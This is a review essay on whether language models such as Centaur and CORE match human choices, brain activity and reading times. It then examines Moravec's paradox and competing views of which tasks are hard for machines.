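Comparison is limited to models that somebody has built. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that some brain functions shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. Their examples include episodic memory and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). If they are right, models trained only on records of behaviour may all lack the same functions, and the best of them could still win every comparison.

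## How closely models match human behaviour and brain activity

Researchers have compared language models with people using millions of laboratory choices, recordings of brain activity, and the time readers spend on each word. A model that closely matches people on these measures may simply be a useful predictor, without working the way people do. It may share a representation with people, meaning it encodes the same distinctions, for example by storing "loan" close to "debt". Or it may share a mechanism, meaning it also goes through the same steps to reach an answer. Useful prediction is by far the easiest of these to demonstrate.

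### A language model trained on psychology experiments

The best-known attempt to match human behaviour is Centaur, a model that a team led by Marcel Binz, a cognitive scientist at the German research centre Helmholtz Munich, published in *Nature* in July 2025. According to the preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), the team took Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, and trained it on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The tasks included choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts and sending spaceships to distant planets to look for treasure.

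The team wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, the events of each trial and the person's responses. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights, equal in number to 0.15% of the original weights, and only to make the human responses more probable. The team trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. The score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each human response. Lower is better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. The percentages in the table convert each score to a typical probability for the person's choice.

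| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Spaceship task retold with magic carpets | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

Centaur predicted the behaviour of people who were not in its training data better than the specialized models did in every experiment but one. Psychologists had designed each specialized model for a particular kind of task, while Centaur used the same weights for every task. The experiment in which people chose among three slot machines makes Centaur look somewhat better than it is, because the specialized model there barely did better than guessing.

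Centaur also predicted something that nobody had trained it on. People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose, and the spread of Centaur's probabilities accounted for 58% of the variance in nearly four million response times. The figure for the specialized models was 38%. (Both figures include variance explained by other terms in the statistical analysis, so the difference is more informative than the level.)

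### What happens without the instructions

Centaur may have learned shortcuts that work in Psych-101 without learning much about people. For example, someone who has pressed the same key five times will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raised this objection in 2025, and *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested it on the four tasks where Centaur did best.

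Liu and Ding first removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks. It also beat them on two of the four when it received only a list of past key presses. In another test, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. Centaur largely ignored the order and again beat the specialized models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Its predictions were still significantly better with the original text.

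The test with the letter J is weaker than it looks, because Centaur had to predict what a person did, and the text after the false instruction showed that person repeatedly pressing other keys. A human reader asked to guess the person's next move would also have concluded that they were ignoring the instruction. The test with the list of key presses is fairer, and in that test Centaur lost its advantage on half the tasks.

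Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader version with eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101 themselves. They removed information in stages and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived. With $k$ response options, guessing scores $\ln k$, so the share retained is

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

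Random guessing between two options scores about 0.69, and lower scores are better. If removing some text worsens a model's score from 0.44 to 0.48, its advantage over guessing shrinks from 0.25 to 0.21, so it retains 84% of that advantage. Oh and Gobet found the same average retention over 27 experiments when they removed only the instructions. They then kept the layout of every trial but replaced its content with vague phrases such as "some points" or "a shape", and retention fell to −12%. It fell to −26% when only the choices and a minimal instruction remained.

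These results are strong evidence against the idea that past choices alone are enough, though past choices may still contain some information. A model that knew nothing could score zero by guessing, so the negative scores show that the models became confidently wrong when they received text unlike anything in their training. A model trained from the start on choices alone might do better.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, since those trials are independent. It did change the predictions in a task where each offer of money depends on the person's previous answer. So the models had learned when order matters, which copying recent key presses wouldn't explain. But Oh and Gobet don't consider such models theories of the mind. They recommend using them to estimate how predictable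 people are in a given experiment, so that psychologists can find where their own theories fall short.

### Predicting a person and behaving like one

A model that predicts people well may still behave quite unlike them. In Centaur's main test, the text always contained the real person's earlier choices, which kept correcting the model. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this problem using a rule that repeats the last choice. If somebody finds the better of two slot machines and sticks with it, the rule predicts nearly every choice correctly. But if the rule plays by itself, it never leaves the machine it started on.

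Namazova and colleagues therefore let Centaur play. In one task, the first machine paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 trials the two switched. People and animals change machines within several trials of such a switch. Centaur did so only weakly, and in some runs it never changed at all. Llama, which predicted choices less well, adapted more naturally. (For this task the team compared the models with simulated choices from a standard theory of learning, not with new human data.)

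In another task, people explore an unfamiliar machine more when they have six choices left than when they have only one. Centaur didn't show this effect, even though the task was part of its training. Centaur also made far more errors than people do in a card-sorting test outside its training, which requires noticing when the hidden sorting rule changes.

Binz and colleagues had also run simulations of this kind, and reported that Centaur's overall rewards and degree of exploration were about the same as people's in the same exploration task. Namazova's team instead tracked the proportion of good choices from trial to trial, and on this measure Centaur did not match people. The more detailed comparison is the better test of a shared mechanism, because a model can reach similar totals by making different choices along the way.

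Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, looked for behaviour that no person could produce. According to the *Science* news story *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), his team found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and that it could be made to give reaction times of one millisecond. These failures matter because limits like the seven digits are among the best clues to how human memory works. A transformer can use every earlier token, so its design creates no such limit, and training on Psych-101 evidently didn't give Centaur one in general form.

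Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that Centaur could have learned almost any regular pattern, including ones that human psychology could not produce. A serious theory of memory rules out people remembering long lists better than short ones, but Centaur would presumably have learned that pattern just as readily if it had been in the data. They also point out that the original participants often saw pictures or worked under time pressure, while Centaur read a description. Nobody had tested whether people given the same written version would behave like the original participants.

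### How Centaur's authors replied

Binz immediately conceded part of the criticism. When The New York Times (2025) asked him whether Centaur pointed to a new theory of the mind, he said that it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box". He hoped it would serve as a benchmark for theories. The Centaur team had not responded by the time Live Science reported on Liu and Ding's work in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*.

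The most substantial reply so far is a different model. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built CORE from principles that psychologists already accepted, such as learning from errors and forgetting. It has 452,608 weights, while Centaur has about 155,000 times as many. CORE reads the session as a string of speech sounds and passes it through six layers of memory. Each layer stores associations in a table of numbers. With a single number $m$ in place of the table, the update is

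$$m_t = \alpha_t m_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(x_t - \alpha_t m_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the new input, $\alpha_t$ controls forgetting and $\beta_t$ controls learning. Suppose the memory holds 0.5 and decays to 0.45, and the input is 1. The error is 0.55, so with a learning rate of 0.4 the memory rises by 0.22 to 0.67. CORE learns to set both rates from the context. It often learned more slowly as evidence accumulated within a game, which is statistically sound.

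Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to 137 experiments from 62 studies. On people it had not been fitted to, its score works out at about 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.65 for Centaur (lower is better), and it did better in 47 of the 62 studies. The comparison favours CORE, because Centaur had trained on only some of those experiments. A standard transformer of similar layout, trained on the same experiments as CORE, scored about 0.55 and did worse than CORE in all 62 studies.

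CORE also completed the experimental tasks by itself, which addresses the complaint about Centaur more directly. It reproduced 50 of 67 effects reported in the original studies. It did best on exploration and learning from rewards, and worst on language and social judgment, where people use knowledge from outside the laboratory. It reproduced only 22 effects when Binz and Schulz cut it to a single layer, and 42 when they removed forgetting.

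Removing components in this way belongs to the last of Shah and colleagues' four stages, and it makes CORE a better candidate than Centaur for a mechanism shared with people. It shows that CORE needs its layers and its forgetting, but it does not show that people use them too. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that CORE's computations are not interpretable, although its principles are.

### CogGym and the human ceiling

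Centaur and CORE were both trained on human choices. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of ordinary language models with people. It contains 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning from 100 published papers. In these experiments, people used text, images or video to judge, for example, who was to blame for an accident, what somebody wanted, or where a falling object would land.

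AI agents converted each experiment into a file in a standard format, and a researcher compared it with the original and sent back corrections until the two versions matched. The web page for people and the prompt for models came from the same file. Wu and colleagues ran every trial ten times on each of 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026.

They measured model-human fit with R², the squared correlation between people's average answers and the model's. If $h_i$ is the average human answer to question $i$, $m_i$ is the model's, and bars mark the averages over all questions, then

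$$R^2 = \frac{\left[\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)\right]^2}{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2\;\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}$$

Suppose people rate the blame in four stories at 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, and a model rates it at 30, 35, 75 and 60. R², the squared correlation between the two sets of ratings, is 1,300² / (2,000 × 1,350), or about 0.63, so the model's ratings account for about 63% of the variance in people's ratings. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and colleagues compared the proportion of people who chose each option with the proportion of the model's runs that did. They calculated R² for each experiment and then averaged the results.

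R² doesn't capture some errors, since it would be the same if the model had rated every story 20 points higher. It also doesn't measure disagreement among people, so Wu and colleagues added a second measure, which compares the full distribution of human answers with a distribution the model was asked to estimate. The measure ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1.

We shouldn't expect any model to reach an R² of 1, because a different group of people wouldn't either. Wu and colleagues estimated the ceiling by randomly splitting an experiment's participants into halves and comparing the halves, 100 times. Averages from half a group are noisier than averages from the whole group, so they applied a standard correction. If the halves correlate at $r$, the estimate for the full group is $2r/(1+r)$, so 0.90 becomes about 0.95. They could do this for 179 of the 258 experiments.

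| Material | Average model, R² | Best model, R² | Human ceiling, R² | Best model, spread | Human limit, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Images | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Video | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Suppose people's average ratings typically vary by 20 points from one question to the next. Always guessing the overall average would then typically be off by 20 points. Predictions based on another group of people's ratings would be off by about 5, and the best models' predictions would be off by about 13 for text and 15 for video. The best models therefore capture a good deal of how people judge things, but they are much less accurate than asking another group of people.

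Wu and colleagues checked several explanations for the gap that wouldn't count against the models. They repeated 15 randomly chosen experiments with 521 new people, whose averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 0.84 is probably a more realistic ceiling than 0.93, since a repeated study also differs in when it takes place and whom it recruits. This lower ceiling makes the gap smaller but doesn't remove it.

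Better reasoning does not seem to explain why the models differ from people. Only 11 experiments reported how often people were right. In those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be chance, and Gemini resembled people more in the experiments where its accuracy was relatively high. Remembering the published papers did not seem to help Gemini match people either. It could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but whether it could recall the title was not significantly related to how closely it matched people.

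### Why fit rises more slowly than test scores

Newer and larger models match people better, but this match improved much more gradually than the CogGym models' scores on standard tests of mathematics, coding and science, which came close to perfect over the same two years. Among models with public weights, size explained most of the improvement in the match. Once Wu and colleagues allowed for size, newer models did not match people significantly better on text or images, and matched them only slightly better on video.

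The comparison needs care, because R² and the percentage of correct answers are different scales, and a model can get the maximum score on a test because the test was easy. Wu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes mainly from training. Mathematics problems provide endless verifiable rewards for training, but no program can check whether a model assigns as much blame as people would.

Training after pretraining may make models less human-like. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, and used it to compare models that had only been pretrained with versions that developers had trained further. The further-trained versions predicted people's responses less accurately in almost every comparison, whether developers had trained them to follow instructions,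 to reason or to handle images. The average drop in accuracy was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations, but in Alibaba's Qwen family it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

The loss was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. People make systematic mistakes in reasoning, and a model that has learned from human writing may reproduce them until training for correct answers removes them. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference to how well it predicted that person's behaviour. The results are a warning for researchers who use chatbots in place of volunteers, because chatbots are the most convenient models to use but behave less like people than the models they were built from.

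### Predicting brain activity

To compare a language model with a brain, researchers give both the same sentences. For sentence $i$, they take the model's internal vector $\mathbf{h}_i$, which may contain thousands of numbers, and record the activity $y_i$ at one place in a person's brain. They then look for weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ that turn one into the other:

$$\hat{y}_i = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b$$

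Researchers choose the weights using some of the sentences and test the predictions on the rest. Brain recordings are noisy, so they often divide the resulting correlation by an estimate of the highest correlation any model could achieve. If that estimate is 0.4, a correlation of 0.3 counts as 75%.

Early studies found close matches between language models and brain activity. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with several sets of brain recordings. In some sets, the best model predicted nearly all of the predictable variance. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity. In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded activity from electrodes on the surface of the brain in nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The team found information about each word in the patients' brain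 activity before the word was spoken, and concluded that brains, like language models, continually predict what comes next.

Later work found simpler explanations for much of this. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed Schrimpf's three datasets in 2024. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made close together look alike. The earlier analysis assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, which often put neighbouring sentences in different sets, so test recordings could be predicted from similar ones in the training set. With random splits, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

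The team then kept whole stretches of text together and focused on recordings of people reading short passages. Untrained networks had earlier scored surprisingly well, which suggested that the transformer design itself was brain-like. Now they explained nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage could explain. Trained networks did better, but those two features and a fixed vector for each word accounted for most of their success. Only a small remainder depended on the meaning of words in context and on sentence structure.

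Goldstein's finding has a similar difficulty, because neighbouring words carry information about each other. After "peanut butter and", the brain activity evoked by those words will be related to "jelly" whether or not the brain predicts it. In 2025 Inés Schönmann and colleagues found the same apparent signs of prediction in the sound of the speech and in the vectors of earlier words, although neither can predict anything.

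There is decent evidence that models and human brains share a representation of word meaning. Words that have similar vectors in a model tend to evoke similar brain activity. But this is also true of a table of fixed word vectors, which doesn't process sentences at all, so we can't learn much from the match about how people combine words into thoughts.

Centaur's brain results have the same limitation, though the comparison is better controlled. Binz and colleagues used vectors from Centaur and Llama to predict the brain scans of 94 people doing a version of the spaceship task, and Centaur's vectors gave consistently better predictions. Both models have the same architecture and were analysed the same way, so training on human choices seems to have brought some of Centaur's internal distinctions closer to those in the brain. Centaur's large advantage over a traditional psychological model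 is less impressive, because its vectors give the analysis far more numbers to work with. Orr and colleagues call the claim of a match with the brain "serious overreach", since nobody has said which part of Centaur corresponds to which part of a brain.

### Why better predictors of text are worse predictors of readers

In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler tested language models from several families, including GPT-2, on two collections of reading times. Within each family, the larger models predicted the text better but were worse at predicting reading times. Among small models, those that predicted text better had generally predicted reading times better too, as would be expected if people read by predicting the next word.

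The largest errors came from words such as names, which the larger models predicted much more easily than human readers do. Suppose a surname surprises a reader by 10 bits, and each bit adds 4 milliseconds of reading time (both figures are invented). The reader should slow down by 40 milliseconds. A small model that also assigns the name 10 bits will predict this delay correctly. A larger model trained on thousands of web pages that mention the person may assign only 4 bits, and so predict a delay of 16 milliseconds.

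Oh, Schuler and Shisen Yue later traced most of the effect to rare words, which large models learn to predict far better than people can. In a separate experiment, the fit to reading times was best after about two billion tokens of training, a tiny fraction of what current models get, and worsened with more training.

Oh and the linguist Tal Linzen describe such models as superhuman and attribute this to two kinds of memory. The models remember far more facts and phrases from training than any reader does, and they keep every earlier word of the passage available, while readers forget the exact wording. Bowers's 256 digits are an extreme case of the second kind. Oh and Linzen therefore want to build models with more human-like memory. Further training as a chatbot doesn't help either, since models that have only been pretrained predict reading times better, according to research that Binz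 and colleagues cite in their work on Psych-201.

A model that had memorised less would still underestimate how much garden-path sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell" slow readers down, because this problem, unlike the one with names, doesn't depend on factual knowledge. In 2024 Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues reported an experiment in which 2,000 readers slowed down far more at the critical words than surprisal predicted. Readers probably have to go back and rebuild the sentence, and the probability of "fell" doesn't measure that work. Surprisal is a useful predictor of reading times for ordinary text, but reading seems to involve at least one step that it leaves out.

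## Three views of what machines find hard

A reader who goes back to reinterpret a garden-path sentence switches from quick, automatic reading to slower, more deliberate work. The second claim about generative models is that machines managed the quick kind of work first. Many AI researchers have long believed nearly the opposite, and others doubt that there is any general order.

### Reasoning is easy and seeing is hard

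The best-known version of the opposite view is Moravec's paradox, from the 1988 book *Mind Children* by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He thought it was fairly easy to get a computer to play checkers like an adult, but "difficult or impossible" to get one to see and move like a one-year-old.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) compares the progress of reasoning programs with that of robot programs. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs were about as good and as fast as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that ranked among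 the world's top 100 chess players if somebody typed in the moves, but roboticists could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

Moravec also tried to measure the gap. He compared the retina's circuits for detecting edges and motion with computer programs that do the same, and estimated that matching a retina would take a billion computations per second. He scaled this up to ten trillion for the whole brain. In arithmetic, computers far outperform people. William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, finishing in 1873, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. Moravec concluded that an average computer was a million times more capable than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

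Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became efficiently organized for these tasks. We don't notice how good we are at them because other people and most animals are good at them too. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought we are still rather bad at it. In *Mind Children* he called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because much older and mostly unconscious knowledge supports it.

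If reasoning depends on knowledge gained from perceiving and acting, a program without such knowledge should reason badly about anything outside a small formal world. Moravec accepted this, and complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. His claim that reasoning is easy for machines therefore applied only to problems that people had already reduced to clear facts and rules. He counted common sense, like perception, among the hard things.

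The claim also assumed a particular way of building AI. In 1991 Moravec listed neural networks among the fads that had produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese article about a recent interview with him, reports that he thinks AI is roughly on the schedule he predicted. But he admits he expected programs made of hand-coded modules, whereas today's networks learn their abilities from data.

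### Putting numbers on evolution

Moravec's paradox remains popular. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) restates it with the example that walking is hard for computers and chess is easy. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, had developed the evolutionary explanation in more detail in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). He thought the age of a skill couldn't be the whole explanation, because basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

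Erdil began by estimating how much computation a person's learning takes. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. He counted each firing of a synapse as roughly one arithmetic operation, and took a billion seconds as the time a person lives before the age of about 30:

$$10^{14}\ \text{synapses} \times (1\ \text{to}\ 100)\ \text{firings per second} \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{23}\ \text{to}\ 10^{25}\ \text{operations}$$

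The first two terms give $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ operations per second, or 10 to 1,000 times Moravec's figure. Erdil argued that the leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least as much computation as a brain and far more data, so they should have been superhuman if the brain's algorithms were no better than theirs. He concluded that the brain must have much better algorithms, at least for some tasks.

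Evolution can't have provided these advantages by encoding knowledge directly in our genes. At one byte per synapse, a brain would hold 100 terabytes, while the genome's three billion base pairs hold less than one gigabyte. The genome has room for the brain's general layout, its methods of learning and some basic instincts, and people have to learn the rest. On this account, evolution is more like designing a neural network than training one.

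Erdil expects the brain's algorithms to be best where a skill is old and being better at it greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it. Abstract reasoning is too recent for evolution to have improved it much.

Erdil also explains why the paradox seems surprising. We tend to call a task hard if some people are much better at it than others. Some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others for genetic reasons, but nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's. Erdil thinks people differ little on the tasks evolution has optimized most, so we wrongly judge those tasks to be easy. He therefore suggests forecasting automation from the gap between typical people and the best people after equal training. The wider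 the gap, the sooner machines should take over the task. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies this idea to American jobs, combining differences in human performance with three other factors, such as how much training data exists.

But a narrow gap can have other causes. Almost all adults play tic-tac-toe equally well because the game is so simple, and a computer can easily play it perfectly. Everyone is equally good at guessing coin tosses, though evolution hasn't perfected that skill. Erdil himself treats the gap as one signal among many.

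Erdil's evolutionary argument also risks being circular. It assumes that evolution found much better algorithms for seeing and moving than engineers have, but much of the evidence for this is that machines see and move badly, which is what the argument is supposed to explain. He acknowledges that this evidence isn't decisive.

In December 2024 he made a testable forecast that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing, composing and digital art before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. So far he has been right that mathematics would come before manual work. Frank (2026) reported in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that in autumn 2026 OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results produced by its machines. Newman (2026) observed in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that there was still no robot equivalent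 of ChatGPT.

### For networks that learn, the order looks reversed

The opposite order seemed obvious to many people who watched neural networks improve in the 2010s. The writer Sarah Constantin argued for it in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, which she published in February 2019, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-2. She had earlier suggested that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but mostly could not do effortful attention or explicit reasoning.

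When Constantin skimmed some samples of GPT-2's writing that OpenAI had published, they looked completely normal. A report about the discovery of unicorns read like a real press release, and a battle scene read like *The Lord of the Rings*. When she read them carefully, they stopped making sense. The unicorns had a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. In the battle scene, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. Another sample gave the size of a human brain as one and a half cubic centimetres, nearly a thousand times too small.

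Some of Constantin's acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong with the samples even when she asked them to look. She was interested in a sample about Spanish history and saw that it was absurd, but one about video games bored her and seemed fine. She concluded that GPT-2 could "pass the Turing test against humans on autopilot". A machine passes the Turing test if people can't tell its conversation from a person's.

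Constantin suspected that people also speak on autopilot much of the time. The economist Robin Hanson had written that most of his students learn which words go together without learning the underlying ideas, and that most get an exam question wrong when the right answer differs from the one the words suggest. Constantin had noticed something similar in job interviews, where every applicant seemed bright in conversation but the vast majority couldn't solve a simple maths problem.

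The samples are good evidence about how people read, because people who skim can miss plain contradictions whoever or whatever wrote the text. They are much weaker evidence about how people speak. A skimming reader might also miss the mistakes in a carefully written hoax, and that wouldn't mean the hoaxer's mind worked like the reader's. Hanson's students are more relevant, but many different mechanisms could produce the expected answer without understanding it. OpenAI also selected the samples, which made GPT-2 look better than it usually was.

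Some of GPT-2's mistakes fit Moravec's view. He counted common sense as part of the hard problem, and that includes knowing from experience that dusk doesn't follow morning mist. The contradiction about the horns is different, because a 1960s logic program could have caught it if somebody had entered the two statements as formulas. Moravec's and Constantin's views conflict less than they seem to, partly because the two writers mean different things by "reasoning". Moravec mostly meant applying explicit rules to facts that people had prepared, while Constantin also meant checking whether ordinary sentences make sense together.

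Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar distinction in a conference talk in December 2019. In his slides, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), he labelled Kahneman's intuitive System 1 "Current DL" (deep learning) and the deliberate System 2 "Future DL". He asked whether larger networks, more data and faster computers would be enough to reach System 2, and pointed out that networks still made stupid errors and needed far more examples than people do.

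Bengio put language in System 2, whereas Constantin had concluded from GPT-2 that much fluent language needs no deliberate thought. If Constantin was right, easy conversation belongs to System 1 and careful argument to System 2.

Bengio's labels described the networks of 2019, and he didn't think neural networks would remain unable to reason. In the abstract for the talk, he expected attention, an operation that language models now rely on heavily, to help networks focus on a few concepts at a time, as people do in conscious thought.

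### A slow system for machines

By 2023 language models could do some arithmetic, though badly. A forum post from that year, *Do LLMs dream of emergent sheep?*, suggested that the models had developed their own System 2, which was slow, effortful and unreliable, like ours. The post also compared a model connected to a mathematics program with a person using a calculator. Both gave better answers while they had the tool, but neither was any better at mathematics afterwards.

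The word "effortful" fits people better than models. A standard language model does about the same amount of work for an easy token as for a hard one, so it can do more work on a difficult problem only by writing more steps. One reply to the post explained that a language model is very large but does few things one after another. A network with 80 layers, for example, has 80 stages in which to produce its next token. If it writes 200 tokens of working first, it can pass information through 16,000 stages, because each token becomes part of the input for the next.

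The unreliability has a simple arithmetical cause. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes 100 single-digit multiplications, before any adding. Suppose a network gets each of them right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent. It will get all of them right with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If the network got each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing the calculation without error would rise to about 90%. A small error rate therefore spoils many long calculations, whereas a conversation can still make sense with one odd word in every hundred. Networks can also improve quickly at formal reasoning, because slightly better accuracy at each step, or routinely checking the steps, can turn frequent failure into frequent success.

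The post raised the possibility that such models' logical reasoning might have a limit that would keep them from proving theorems or writing better code than people. The replies were more optimistic. They blamed the training, which mostly rewarded imitating human text, and suggested that networks would need another kind of training for mathematics to come naturally. DeepSeek's training with verifiable rewards did this two years later, so the second view is hard to treat as a lasting rule.

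### Newell's myth

Before Moravec's book appeared, Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, had rejected the idea that reasoning is easy for machines and perception is hard. In a history of the field's disputes, Newell (1983) called this idea a "myth" and explained how it arose.

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, two groups of researchers were trying to build intelligent machines. One group described these machines in terms of continuous quantities, as physicists and engineers do, and worked mainly on recognizing letters, speech and pictures. The standard example is the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. The other group wrote programs that manipulated symbols, and worked mainly on games, puzzles and proofs. Newell belonged to this group, which became known as the AI community.

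The AI community saw recognition as intellectually trivial compared with proving theorems. According to Newell, this led to the myth that the higher functions were easy to automate and those we share with animals were very difficult. His own explanation was that each group had chosen tasks that suited its kind of system. By 1965 the two fields had largely separated. In 1971 the organizers of the main international AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely about pattern recognition.

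Newell's account explains the first two views well. Moravec had hand-written programs in mind, and these do well when somebody can state the rules of a task. Nobody can write down the rules for recognizing a cat, but a network can learn to do it from photographs, which are easy to collect. If this account is right, which tasks are hard for a machine depends largely on whether it follows hand-written rules or learns from examples.

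His explanation doesn't fit reasoning models as neatly, since DeepSeek changed only the training and not the class of system.

### How choosing tasks can create a paradox

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts the paradox for a different reason. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox properly. To do so, researchers would have to measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then compare the two. The result would depend heavily on which tasks they chose.

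AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, and tend to avoid tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices. They are interested in tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing soccer, because people prove that these tasks can be done. They also work on tasks such as searching the web, where machines do something useful that people can't. Narayanan thinks this way of choosing tasks could by itself produce the appearance of a paradox.

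An invented example shows how. Suppose there are 100 tasks, spread evenly over the four possible combinations:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 | 25 |
| Hard for people | 25 | 25 |

Knowing that a task is hard for people tells you nothing about whether it is hard for machines, because half of the hard tasks are and so are half of the easy ones. For a table like this, statisticians use a correlation called phi:

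$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers in the top row, and $c$ and $d$ are those in the bottom row. With 25 tasks in every cell, $\phi$ is 0. If we remove the tasks that are easy for both people and machines and those that are hard for both, $a$ and $d$ become 0. In the 50 tasks that remain, $\phi$ is −1 and human and machine difficulty are perfect opposites, even though nothing about people or machines has changed.

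Researchers could get a negative correlation without ignoring the boring cells completely. If they kept 5 tasks in each of those cells and all 25 in each of the others, $\phi$ would still be about −0.67.

This shows that selection could create the whole paradox, but not that it did. Nobody knows how many tasks belong in each cell, or even how to count them. Recognizing faces, for example, could count as one task or as one task for every face. The robots of the 1970s took hours to pick up blocks. Selection can explain why people treated such cases as examples of a general rule, but not why the robots were so slow.

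Some recent benchmarks allow a partial test, because they report how hard the same tasks are for people and for machines. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested five AI models on long computer tasks. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and called a task hard for the models if their average score on it was below 0.3 out of 1.

| Expected time for a person | Tasks that were hard for the models |
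|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

The percentages rise as the tasks get longer, whereas they should fall if the paradox were a general rule. The short tasks are a partial exception, since only 11.1% of them were easy for the models. The researchers attribute this to the demands of perceiving the screen and interacting with it.

*CogToM* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about what other people think, want and perceive. The researchers treated a type of question as easy for people if two experts nearly always agreed on the answers. Models mostly did well where the experts agreed and worse where they didn't. But on some types of question the experts agreed more than 90% of the time, while the models' average accuracy was between 30% and 80%. The researchers call these types an example of Moravec's paradox.

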